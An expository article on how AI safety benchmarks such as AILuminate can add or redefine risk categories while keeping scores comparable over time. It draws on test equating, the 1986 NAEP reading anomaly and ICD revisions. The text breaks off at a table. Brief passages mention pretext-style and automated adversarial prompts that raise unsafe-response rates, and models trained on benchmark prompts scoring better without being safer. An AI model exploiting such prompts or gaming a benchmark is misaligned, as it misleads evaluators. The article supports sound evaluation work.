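# Adding risk categories to AI safety benchmarks while keeping results comparable over time

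## What a safety benchmark consists of and how it grows

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI system gives responses that could lead to harm. Testers send the system a fixed collection of prompts, label each response safe or unsafe under written rules, and report the percentage that are unsafe, called the violation rate. A lower rate is better. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks.

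People use safety benchmark scores to compare today's systems with one another and to check whether this year's systems are safer than last year's. Comparing over time is harder because the list of harms worth testing keeps growing, and each addition changes the test.

AILuminate is a convenient example because it is large, well documented and still changing. Its publisher, MLCommons, is a nonprofit that grew out of a community for benchmarking the speed of machine-learning hardware and software. Version 1.0 came out in December 2024, and AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) described it as a testing framework for general-purpose language models. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of its design.

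### The parts

A benchmark starts from a taxonomy, a list of risk categories and their definitions. MLCommons calls them hazard categories, and AILuminate v1.0 has 12, including violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, privacy, hate and specialized advice. Each definition separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Under violent crimes, a response may describe a crime or give information about it, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Some of these rules are odd. For example, a medical answer passes under specialized advice if it carries a disclaimer, and under the guidelines, raters must ignore whether the advice is true.

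An item is one test case, consisting of a prompt and the rule for scoring the response. AILuminate v1.0 has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 hidden prompts for official grading. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, and each has 1,000 prompts per category. Three main suppliers wrote the prompts on commission, imitating two kinds of user. One makes the harmful request directly, while the other knows a little about AI safety and tries a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Only a tenth of the practice set is public, and the official set stays confidential so that developers cannot tune their systems to it.

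A judge then labels the responses. Each system produces 12,000, too many for human raters, so AILuminate uses an ensemble of language models, some of them fine-tuned on responses that three human raters had labelled by majority vote. MLCommons keeps the exact models and the rule for combining their verdicts secret, because a developer who had them could build the judge into a product as a filter and get a perfect score even if the product still gave some unsafe responses. The designers deliberately minimised the rate at which the judge passes unsafe responses, and as a result it flags many safe ones.

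The test settings specify how the system receives prompts. In v1.0, tests are text-only and in English, and each consists of one prompt and one response, with no other conversation. The system should run with the same options its ordinary users get, including the temperature, which controls randomness in the output. Some of the systems ran behind their makers' own interfaces, where the maker can add safety filters, so the benchmark often tests a whole product rather than the model alone.

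The scoring rule is short:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%$$

A system with 120 unsafe responses to 12,000 prompts scores 1%. Each category's score is calculated the same way from its 1,000 prompts. Because the categories are equal in size, each counts for one twelfth of the overall score. The report then converts each percentage into one of five grades, mostly by comparing it with the score of a reference system.

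A *version* of a benchmark is a fixed combination of taxonomy, items, judge, test settings and scoring rule. If MLCommons replaces any one of them, the next score comes from a different test, even if the name on the report is the same.

### A score is an observation

It is tempting to speak of a model's violation rate as if it were a fact about the model, like its number of parameters. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues against this. A result is an observation, which a model, an instrument and a procedure produce together on a particular date. Costa's subject is forecasts of AI capability, and safety comes up only in passing, but the bookkeeping carries over. In a slightly simplified form it reads:

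$$Y = h_v(\theta_{m,t};\ p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

| Term | What it stands for | In a run of AILuminate v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| $Y$ | the result | the violation rate |
| $m$ | the model | the chatbot under test |
| $v$ | the benchmark version | the v1.0 taxonomy and prompts |
| $p$ | the protocol | one prompt, one response, the system's usual options |
| $r$ | the resource budget | how much computation the system may spend on a response |
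| $j$ | the judge | the ensemble of language models |
| $t$ | the date | when the run took place |
| $\theta$ | the latent quantity behind the result | the system's underlying tendency to respond unsafely |
| $h_v$ | the function from tendency to score | how strongly these particular prompts bring the tendency out |
| $\varepsilon$ | error | chance in the choice of prompts and in the responses |

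Costa lists the judge and the protocol separately from the version, whereas the definition above includes them in it. Listing them separately helps trace where a change came from. The date matters because a company can update a hosted model without renaming it. Also, $\theta$ need not be a single number, because how readily a system helps with weapons and how often it gives medical advice without a disclaimer could easily change in opposite directions.

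Costa calls the equation an accounting identity and does not fit it to data, so it predicts nothing by itself. It is useful for interpreting the difference between two results. If a developer tests an old model and its successor with the same benchmark version, protocol, budget and judge, the difference between their scores reflects the difference in $\theta$, plus noise. If the benchmark version also changed between the tests, the score difference combines a change in $\theta$ with a change in $h$, and the two cannot be separated from that one number.

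Changing the judge can substantially change a system's reported violation rate even if the system stays the same. If a system gives unsafe responses 1% of the time, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the reported rate is about 3%. A better judge that wrongly flags only 1% of the safe responses would lower the reported rate to about 2%, a fall of one third. By comparison, with a true rate of 1%, chance in the choice of 12,000 independent prompts gives a standard error of only about 0.09 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues rank judge errors as the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in AILuminate.

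### Five kinds of change

"Updating the benchmark" can mean several things, and they disturb different terms of the equation.

The most visible way a benchmark grows is by adding a **new risk category**. AILuminate v1.0 left out social bias, and MLCommons explains that such hazards need a longer context or repeated interactions. A group of researchers has since worked on a test for gender stereotypes. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender of the person concerned (one example plays on the idea that ballet is for girls) and compare the sentiment of the two responses. A judge that reads one response at a time cannot make this comparison, so the category would need its own scoring method as well as its own prompts.

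A new category definition could also change verdicts on old items. Human raters for v1.0 mark a response as unsafe if it violates any category, whichever category the prompt belongs to. A response to a hate prompt that passes today might therefore fail once a bias policy exists.

**New items in an old category** may be harder or easier than those they replace, even though the category and its definition stay the same. MLCommons holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set, partly to check whether systems have become suspiciously good at the old ones. Wording can matter a great deal. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which an automated search raised the effectiveness of prompts at eliciting harmful behaviour from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. That search was designed to break the model, so ordinary replacement prompts should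 differ far less, but a shared category doesn't guarantee that two sets of prompts are equally hard.

A **changed definition** can change the verdicts even when the prompts and responses stay the same. Psychiatric specialists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab reviewed responses in the suicide and self-harm category, looking for unacceptable ones that an average rater may miss. They also proposed grading by the level of suicidal ideation that a prompt reveals. If MLCommons adopts these criteria, some responses that used to count as safe will probably count as unsafe, and the violation rate in that category will rise even though no system has become worse. The written standard has kept changing in any case, and had reached v1.4 by the time of *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which scores responses on two dimensions, legitimization and enablement.

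A **changed judge or protocol** alters how testers apply the written policy without changing the policy itself. The 2024 pilot of the MLCommons benchmark, v0.5, used one automated judge, Meta's Llama Guard, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). Version 1.0 introduced the ensemble. Allowing longer responses or using a different system prompt would also change how the policy is applied.

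Last, a benchmark can move to a **new modality, language or setting**. AILuminate added French in v1.1 in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Adding images is a bigger step. In a pilot for v1.0, researchers paired the question "Should I drink this?" with a picture of a bleach bottle, so that the danger lay in the combination. Commercial systems gave unsafe responses less than 1% of the time, and open ones up to 14%. But some of the open systems gave safe responses only because they had misunderstood the request, so a low violation rate on images can mean something different from the same rate on text. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also lists a workstream on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

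These five are easier to separate in theory than in a release, as the move from v0.5 to v1.0 shows. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the developers of v0.5 had compiled a list of problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on v1.0 to fix them. They had good reason to fix everything they could at once, but as a result, a difference between a v0.5 score and a v1.0 score can't be attributed to a single change.

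### Why not leave the test alone?

Keeping a test fixed makes its scores comparable over time, but the test will miss new harms. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues classified by type of risk, 170 (81%) test only predefined, known risks, and only two search for harms that nobody had anticipated. A model's scores on a fixed list of risks can improve year after year while a danger outside the list grows.

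A benchmark can also have a blind spot within a category it already covers. Chemical weapons have long been a standard category, but the data company Scale AI, working with a US government centre for AI standards, found that existing tests focused too much on openly harmful requests. It built DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models mostly answered these questions even when they had recognised the possible misuse. A test that only made blunt requests for weapons would not detect this. AILuminate has shown a similar gap between settings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, but all the models tested did worse once testers added adversarial prompts.

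So the test has to change, but a changed test may no longer show whether a model improved. A higher violation rate on the new version could come from a worse model, harder prompts, a stricter definition, or a judge more likely to flag responses. A lower rate is just as ambiguous, and it is more dangerous because people are less likely to question a good result.

### Who needs the trend

Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's top-level grade for people deciding whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. A current score on the current version may be enough for a one-off decision, but problems arise when the decision refers back to an earlier one.

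At nearly every release, developers want to know whether the new model is less safe than the one it will replace, and in which categories, because a regression in self-harm calls for different work from a regression in privacy. If the benchmark has changed since the old model was tested, the two models' scores may not be comparable. The developer can avoid this problem by running both models on the new version of the benchmark, but only if the old model is still available.

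For a buyer, the question usually comes up at renewal or upgrade. A firm that approved a chatbot last year because of its score has to decide whether the updated product still meets the same bar. It may also be more interested in particular categories than in the overall score. For instance, AILuminate's standard allows an organisation to drop sexual content where it poses no hazard, but a children's service would care about that category a great deal. Buyers also lack developers' access to old models and internal tests, so they depend more on published scores.

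Regulators and standards bodies need the longest series of results. To judge whether a rule has worked, or whether voluntary measures are enough, they have to compare generations of systems over several years, during which any benchmark worth using will have changed. They also need to know what the series leaves out. Maple and colleagues hold that a benchmark for procurement, release decisions or regulatory reporting must state why it includes or excludes each hazard and what remains uncovered. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 72 of the 210 benchmarks spelled out which risks they do not cover, so a regulator who relies on one of the other 138 has to work that out alone.

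## What it means for two scores to be comparable

Someone who calls a 2026 safety score "comparable" with a 2024 score may be making any of four claims:

- *Level*: a given violation rate indicates the same tendency to respond unsafely on both versions.
- *Ranking*: both versions put systems in the same order.
- *Change*: if a successor model improves on one version, it improves by the same amount on the other.
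- *Decision*: a system that passes on one version also passes on the other.

One claim can hold while another fails. In the invented example below, two developers, Ash and Birch, each have a model from last year and one from this year, and a buyer accepts violation rates up to 3.5%. The last three columns give the same models' scores on three possible new versions of the benchmark.

| Model | Old version | Doubled | Uneven shift | Reshuffled |
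|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, last year | 4.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Ash, this year | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Birch, last year | 3.6% | 7.2% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Birch, this year | 2.6% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

On the doubled version, the ranking stays the same, but each one-point improvement becomes two points and all four models now fail. On the version with the uneven shift, perhaps because a new category is harder for Birch, both improvements are still one point, but Ash's current model now beats Birch's. On the reshuffled version, the buyer makes the same four decisions as on the old version, but Ash again overtakes Birch and each improvement grows to 1.4 points.

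The claim about level is the strongest. If it holds for every system, so do the other three, apart from noise. Whether the claim about change holds also depends on the unit. Ash's score falls by twice as many percentage points on the doubled version, but by one quarter on both versions. A decision can stay the same even if the level doesn't, provided the threshold changes with the test. AILuminate mostly grades systems against a reference system, so if every score doubled, including the reference's, most grades would stay the same.

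### Equating, common scales and prediction

Exam boards have worked on keeping scores comparable for about a century, because they have to keep replacing their questions. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces this work to the Army Alpha, a US military intelligence test from the First World War. Its designers made several forms of the test to prevent cheating, then checked that the forms were about equally hard.

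Linking means relating scores on one test to scores on another. Equating is the strictest kind, and it lets people use scores from either test interchangeably for any purpose. The US National Academies reserve the word "equating" for forms of a single test that follow the same blueprint, have about the same difficulty and reliability, and are used for the same purposes under the same standardised conditions.

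A weaker kind of linking puts two different tests on a common scale by matching their score distributions in some group of test-takers. In the simplest version, an analyst matches the mean and the spread. If $x$ is a score on the old test, $\mu$ a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation, the matching score on the new test is:

$$y = \mu_{\text{new}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}(x - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

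Prediction has a different aim, which is to guess a test-taker's score on the new test with as little error as possible. The formula gains one term, the correlation $\rho$ between the two tests:

$$\hat{y} = \mu_{\text{new}} + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}(x - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose a group of chatbots averages 3% on the old version with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 5% on the new one with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.8. A chatbot with 4% on the old version gets 7% on the new one by matching and 6.6% by prediction. Matching works in reverse, converting 7% back to 4%, but predicting the old score from 6.6% on the new version gives 3.64%.

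Prediction suits a buyer who has only an old score and wants a rough idea of the new one. It is a bad way to extend a trend line because it pulls every score towards the average, which understates the differences between systems. Matching doesn't do this, but its result depends on the group of chatbots used. With another group, 4% might correspond to 6% or 9%.

Whether two versions have been equated depends on how alike the tests are. The arithmetic alone doesn't show this, because equating often uses the same matching formula.

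### Six requirements and a thirteenth category

Moses gives six requirements for equating. He takes them from a 2006 list by Holland and Dorans, which drew on Kolen and Brennan among others, and adds later clarifications. The last column of the table applies them to the overall score of a benchmark like AILuminate that goes from 12 equal categories to 13.

| Requirement | Meaning | Overall score with a 13th category |
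|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same thing | Fails, unless the new category only measures what the old ones did |
| Same conditions | Instructions, timing, scoring and so on are the same | Depends on the category |
| Equal and high reliability | Both tests are equally precise, and precise enough | Nearly equal, but not always high |
| Equity | At any given level, a test-taker has no reason to prefer either test | Fails |
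| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever group of test-takers an analyst uses | Probably fails |
| Symmetry | Converting a score there and back gives the original score | Holds, if the analyst picks a symmetric formula |

Whether two scores measure the **same construct** is hard to judge because the old score already mixes violent crime with medical advice. This mixture does not rule out comparability. *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans et al., 2014) points out that the questions in a test need not all measure one thing, but the two total scores must measure the same thing, even if it is complex. A score that mixes 12 harms will normally measure something different from one that mixes 13.

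Two mixes of risk categories could still measure the same underlying safety. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, describes two philosophies of measurement that lead to different conclusions about this. If a trait inside the system causes its responses, a new category may be just another effect of that trait, and the construct need not change. But if a score represents a quality by covering as many aspects of it as possible, adding an aspect changes the score's meaning. Federiakin thinks benchmark developers mostly work in the second way without saying so, and a list of hazard categories looks like an attempt at coverage. Only item-level results from many systems can show whether scores in different categories are correlated.

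**Same conditions** would fail for the gender-stereotype test, which compares two responses instead of judging one. A category of ordinary single prompts could use the existing procedure. Moses also mentions conditions outside the test developer's control, such as how people prepare. Chatbot developers have had public practice prompts for the old categories since 2024, and they will have had less time to prepare for the new category when it launches.

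**Reliability** is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. It changes little when 12,000 prompts become 13,000, because at a true rate of 1% the chance error stays at about 0.09 percentage points. A less accurate judge in the new category would lower reliability more. Reliability is also lower when systems are more alike. If their true rates vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, an error of 0.09 points leaves reliability at about 0.99. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 points, the same error lowers it to about 0.55.

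*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary on an earlier version of the list, calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement. That seems too lenient when there is a pass mark. If the maximum passing rate is 3.5%, a system with a true rate of 4% almost never passes a test of 12,000 prompts, but it passes a test of 300 prompts about a third of the time. Its developer would clearly prefer the short test, so the equity requirement would not be met either.

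A new category does the most damage to **equity**. Two chatbots might both score 2% on the old version, while in the new category one scores 2% and the other 20%. Their new overall scores would then be 2.0% and 3.4%. No formula that uses only the old score can convert 2% into both numbers, however much data the analyst collects.

**Population invariance** fails for a similar reason. If the analyst calculates the conversion from products that all have a filter for the new harm, the two versions will look nearly identical, but if the analyst uses systems without a filter, the conversion will add a point or more. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) proposed two measures of how much a link varies between subgroups. A benchmark publisher could use them to check how much the conversion differs between, say, open models and commercial products.

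Educational testers don't meet these requirements perfectly either. Moses describes them as aspirations and notes that critics have called them vague, impractical or even impossible. But a benchmark that adds a category falls well short of them, at least for its overall score. Scores in each of the 12 old categories can still be compared over time without conversion if the publisher keeps the same prompts, judge and settings for those categories, and the new policy doesn't change verdicts on old prompts.

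### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of US schoolchildren since 1969 to find out whether achievement is rising or falling. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that its founders wanted only the percentage of people who could answer each question, with no overall score. After the first mathematics assessment, in 1972–73, NAEP released about half the questions and reused the rest in 1977–78 to measure change.

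In 1983 the Educational Testing Service took over the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) and redesigned it. The new design produced its first data in 1984, along with NAEP's first score scales. It was unclear whether the new results were comparable with the old ones, so NAEP also kept running a smaller version of the original design.

In *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, the education journalist Rothman (1988) reported large, unexplained drops in the 1986 NAEP reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds since the previous assessment, only two years earlier. NAEP delayed publication by at least four months while it investigated. In the technical report, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They couldn't rule out the changes NAEP had made to the assessment process, and they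 couldn't estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

Most members of a panel of outside experts were more definite and blamed the changes in design and administration, Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. They suggested that these changes might have hurt poorer students in particular and so lowered the average. If so, the changes also violated population invariance, and a single correction for all students would have been wrong. Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, dissented and argued that the declines were real.

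NAEP tested students again in 1988 to settle the matter. The resulting analysis is *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), it found that average reading proficiency declined slightly at all ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The steep drop in the 1986 results probably occurred because students saw the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) also attributes the drop partly to the order of the questions.

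So Chall was partly right. Scores had declined, but only slightly. The first analysis showed 13-year-olds improving slightly, while the later one showed them declining slightly. If the later analysis is correct, a change in the test had reversed the direction of that age group's trend. The 1990 report says the results "are not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its published trend.

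The report's best-known advice is "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommends that NAEP use a new question to measure long-range trends only after the question has appeared in two consecutive assessments.

### A fixed test beside a changing one

NAEP could not follow that advice everywhere, because school curricula kept changing. The objectives for the first mathematics assessment included slide-rule computation for 17-year-olds, and by the second assessment students could use calculators on some questions. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (Shepard, 2022) describes a basic conflict between updating the content and keeping results comparable.

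NAEP solved this by continuing with two tests. The long-term trend test goes back to 1971 in reading and 1973 in mathematics, and its content does not follow changes in the curriculum, according to NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for the results. The main test may change, and it began new series with new content in 1990 for mathematics and 1992 for reading. This split dates from the 1984 redesign and was not caused by the reading anomaly, but Zwick writes that the anomaly made NAEP much more cautious about changes that seem minor.

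NAEP has since made decisions about the main test that are similar to the one about a new risk category. In 2009 it added space science and other material to its science framework, judged the change too large for comparison with earlier years and started a new trend. It also revised the grade 12 mathematics test (ages 17 and 18) that year, but continued the existing trend because a bridge study found the 2005 and 2009 versions similar enough. New content therefore does not always break a trend, but NAEP collected evidence before it decided.

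NAEP has had to change even its fixed test. In 2004 it updated the test's procedures, including the rules on accommodations for students with disabilities. It ran the old and new procedures side by side, and Haertel reports that the results differed by only a few points, so the series could continue.

American Institutes for Research's *NAEP Trends* compared the two series from 1990 to 2009 and found highly similar average annual changes, except in mathematics at the elementary and middle-school levels. The choice of test therefore made little difference to the trend in reading, but two respectable mathematics tests showed different trends at those levels over the same period.

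Running two tests is expensive, and the fixed one is easy to cut. By the time Haertel wrote, NAEP had twice postponed the long-term trend round planned for 2016, mainly for budget reasons. Anderson's *The Nation's Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading* reports that the 2025 round left out 17-year-olds for lack of funding. K-12 Dive reported in April 2025 that NAEP's governing board had dropped the 2029 round from its schedule. A benchmark publisher that promises a permanent core set of prompts takes on the same kind of cost.

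### Language models are unusual test-takers

NAEP draws large random samples from millions of students. A safety benchmark may have a few dozen systems, which aren't a random sample, and many of them are closely related systems from the same developers. Federiakin notes that a developer may track a custom model on a custom benchmark with a sample size of one, which rules out most psychometric modelling. Links between versions are imprecise even when the versions share a handful of systems. Costa calculates that links based on six or seven shared systems can reliably detect only distortions of around 25%.

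In other respects, models are easier to test than children. They don't get tired, so each can answer thousands of prompts. A model can also take both versions of a test without practice or fatigue affecting the second result, as long as each prompt starts a new conversation. Moses lists these effects as the difficulty with giving two tests to the same people. Separate conversations also remove the kind of order effect that spoiled the 1986 reading results, though it could return in tests with long conversations or agents that carry memory between tasks.

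Training on the benchmark is a bigger problem. The 9-year-olds tested in 1988 had not studied the 1984 questions, but a new language model may well have trained on old benchmark prompts or close imitations of them. It could then score better on those prompts without being safer in general. NAEP's advice not to change the measure is therefore insufficient for language models, because an unchanged set of prompts can still come to measure something else.

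Finally, developers withdraw old models. NAEP can't retest the children of 1984 either, but each year it can draw a new sample with a full range of reading ability and give half the students the old test. Current chatbots may not cover the full range of earlier scores. If all of them have violation rates below 3%, testing them can't show how a score of 15% on the old version would convert to the new one. Unless a model is open and so remains available, it has to be tested on both versions before its developer withdraws it.

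### When agent results are directly comparable

Comparing scores is more complicated for AI agents, because an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that manages its prompts, memory and tools. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the gap is evidence about the models. If each ran in a harness that its developer had optimised for it, the gap is between two complete products, and the better product may contain the weaker model.

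Zhu and colleagues call two results directly comparable only when three conditions hold. The testers must be asking the same question, for instance which model or which whole agent is better. They must use the same rule to separate the thing under test from its surroundings. They must also treat those surroundings compatibly, either by holding them fixed or by varying them in the same declared way. The tasks, scoring rule, averaging method and treatment of uncertainty should match as well.

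The same distinction applies to chatbots with and without their makers' safety filters. A new risk category changes the set of tasks, so by this standard the old and new overall scores are not directly comparable even if everything else matches.

To continue a series after a revision, Zhu and colleagues propose running some of the same systems on both versions, where possible on paired tasks. If the systems' scores shift by about the same amount and their rankings stay stable, the publisher may present a linked series with the versions marked. If not, the versions should count as separate series. Zhu and colleagues make this proposal in a position paper, do not test it experimentally, and leave its extension to safety evaluations for further study.

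As a test for safety benchmarks, it is useful but incomplete. The uneven shift in the Ash and Birch example would fail it because the ranking changed. But if every score rose by two points, the link would pass, even though Ash's current model would go from 3% to 5% and exceed a buyer's unchanged limit of 3.5%. A series linked this way can support claims about ranking and change, but using it for pass or fail decisions also requires converting the pass mark.

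## Adding, splitting and redefining risk categories

After a revision, a benchmark's category scores can stay comparable even if its overall score doesn't, but only in categories the revision didn't change. Some revisions change an old category on purpose, while others change one by accident because a new category takes over some of its content or gives the judge another reason to fail a response.

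Health statisticians have dealt with similar problems for over a century. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's list of codes for illnesses and causes of death, and a new revision has appeared about every ten years since 1900. In 1999 the United States moved its death statistics from the ninth revision to the tenth. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, give the official account of the change, which raised the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000. It included every basic operation on a taxonomy:

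| Operation | Example from ICD-10 | Effect on the old category's series | Record that preserves the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Newborns get their own code for uremia | Continues, unless the new category affects old cases | Which policies each response violates |
| Split | One code for heart attack becomes six | Continues as the sum of the parts | The old category of each new one |
| Merge | Three codes for essential hypertension become one | Ends, though the combined series can continue | The original category of each item |
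| Redefine | Pneumonia counts as the result of many more conditions | Jumps up or down | Verdicts under both definitions on the same responses |
| Move | Brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain go from circulatory to nervous diseases | Jumps in both categories | A list of the moved items |

Adding a category has opposite effects on existing categories in mortality statistics and AI safety benchmarks. Each death has one underlying cause, so a new code can only reduce the number of deaths assigned to existing codes. In AILuminate, a new category would bring its own prompts, and existing categories would keep theirs. But a response fails if it violates the policy for any category, so a new policy can only raise the failure rates in existing categories. If the judge records which policies each response violates, the publisher can continue an old series by excluding violations of the new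 policy.

After splitting a category, a publisher can still calculate the old category's violation rate if the new categories together cover exactly what it covered and each is weighted by its share of the original prompts. Suppose a publisher splits 1,000 prompts into a category of 200 with a violation rate of 10% and a category of 800 with a rate of 2%. The old category's rate is 3.6%, because 36 responses are unsafe, but a plain average of the two new rates gives 6%. This mistake is easy to make once the publisher has expanded both categories to 1,000 prompts, because they are then the same size.

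After a benchmark merges categories, an analyst can add up their old results to extend the combined series backwards. The separate series stop unless each prompt keeps its original label.

Moving prompts between categories is the hardest change to notice, because the category names can all stay the same. If a violent-crimes category has 1,000 prompts and 40 unsafe responses, its unsafe response rate is 4%. If the publisher moves 100 prompts that account for 20 of the unsafe responses to another category, the rate drops to 2.2%, although the system's answers are the same.

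### From 13 categories to 12

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defined 13 hazard categories, seven of which had tests. AILuminate v1.0 has 12 categories, all with tests. The table compares the two lists using each version's definitions and examples.

| v0.5 category | Tested in v0.5 | v1.0 category | Status | Change in the listed content |
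|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Yes | Violent crimes | Kept | Now lists hate-motivated violence, child abuse and animal abuse |
| Non-violent crimes | Yes | Nonviolent crimes | Kept | Adds cybercrime; no longer lists non-sexual child abuse |
| Sex-related crimes | Yes | Sex-related crimes | Kept | Adds bestiality; no longer lists prostitution or indecent exposure |
| Child sexual exploitation | Yes | Child sexual exploitation | Kept | No longer names the acquisition of abuse material separately |
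| Indiscriminate weapons | Yes | Indiscriminate weapons | Kept | Same five types of weapon |
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | Suicide and self-harm | Kept | No longer lists dangerous challenges and hoaxes |
| Hate | Yes | Hate | Kept, narrower | Now covers demeaning or dehumanizing people; v0.5 also listed violence, emotional harm and exclusion |
| Specialized advice | No | Specialized advice | Kept, wider | Takes in elections |
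| Elections | No | Specialized advice | Merged | Becomes one of four subjects, with finance, health and law |
| Privacy | No | Privacy | Kept | First tests |
| Intellectual property | No | Intellectual property | Kept | First tests |
| Defamation | No | Defamation | Kept | First tests |
| Sexual content | No | Sexual content | Kept | First tests |

MLCommons merged categories once, split none and made no real name changes. None of the v1.0 categories is wholly new, although five had no tests before. The lists only give examples, and Vidgen and colleagues warn that theirs is not exhaustive, so MLCommons didn't necessarily exclude a topic that is missing from a list.

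The categories changed more between v0.5 and v1.0 than a reader would guess from their names. In v0.5, a response that encouraged violence against an ethnic group counted as hate, while v1.0 lists hate-motivated violence under violent crimes. A chart of the two hate scores would therefore compare different mixtures of content, even if the prompts and judge were the same.

The prompts changed as well. Vidgen and colleagues made 43,090 prompts by putting 725 handwritten fragments, such as "make a bomb", into sentence templates. MLCommons commissioned new prompts for v1.0, so the seven categories tested in both versions have no continuous series of scores either.

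In this case the loss was small. Vidgen and colleagues told readers not to use v0.5 to assess safety and anonymized all the models they tested, so nobody outside the project can identify those models and retest them on v1.0. The merger didn't end any series, because neither elections nor specialized advice had been part of the tests. MLCommons can still report election advice separately if it keeps a subject label on each prompt. If the four subjects have equal shares of the prompts, though, the sampling error for election advice will be about twice that for the whole category.

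### Why social bias needs pairs of prompts

Social bias could become AILuminate's thirteenth category. The benchmark's hate policy doesn't fully cover it, because a response can reinforce a stereotype without demeaning anyone. A chatbot that encourages a girl to take up ballet shows bias only if it would encourage a boy less.

That is why the study that Ghosh and colleagues describe uses paired prompts, one that agrees with a stereotype and one that contradicts it. If $s$ is the score that sentiment analysis gives a response, the measure for one pair is:

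$$d = s(\text{response to the stereotypical prompt}) - s(\text{response to the other prompt})$$

This measure doesn't fit easily into a violation rate. A system could favour girls by 0.3 in half the pairs and boys by 0.3 in the other half, and still have an average difference of zero. Averaging the absolute differences would stop them from cancelling out, but chance variation between responses would then look like bias. To count violations, a publisher would have to choose how large a difference is acceptable, and the reported rate would depend heavily on that choice.

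Sentiment is also only a proxy for bias, and measuring it might miss a chatbot that is equally cheerful to everyone but recommends surgery to men and nursing to women. The researchers chose stereotypes that earlier work had documented, so that the prompts would test real biases. They limited the study to binary gender stereotypes from English-speaking US contexts but designed it so that others can add further biases. If a later version added race or religion to the same "social bias" score, results within the new category would again be hard to compare across versions. Reporting a separate score for each kind of bias would avoid this.

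### Coding the same cases twice

If only a definition changes, a publisher can measure the effect directly by applying both definitions to the same responses. Health statisticians do this when a new ICD revision comes in, and US comparability studies go back at least to the fifth revision. For ICD-10, Anderson and colleagues used a large sample of death certificates from 1996, with the underlying cause of each death coded under both revisions. They then calculated a comparability ratio for each cause:

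$$C = \frac{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10}}{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-9}}$$

Pneumonia shows why this was necessary. A death certificate can list several conditions, and coders follow rules to choose the underlying cause, the one that started the chain leading to death. Under ICD-10 they treat pneumonia as a consequence of a much wider range of conditions, so they choose it as the underlying cause much less often. Recorded pneumonia deaths would have fallen in 1999 even if people had died in the same way as in 1998. Anderson and colleagues found substantial breaks in the statistics for pneumonia and influenza, septicemia, Alzheimer's disease and some kidney diseases. The new revision also changed the ranking of some leading causes of death.

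To compare the two years, an analyst multiplies the 1998 death rate by the ratio. The same method works for a safety benchmark. Suppose a judge checks the same 1,000 responses for self-harm violations and finds 40 under the old definition and 50 under the new one. The ratio is 50/40 = 1.25, so an old violation rate of 3% becomes 3.75% under the new definition.

A ratio shows only the net change, so the publisher should also report how many verdicts changed in each direction. The 40 and 50 violations might overlap like this:

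| | Violates the new definition | Doesn't violate it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the old definition | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Doesn't violate it | 12 | 948 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

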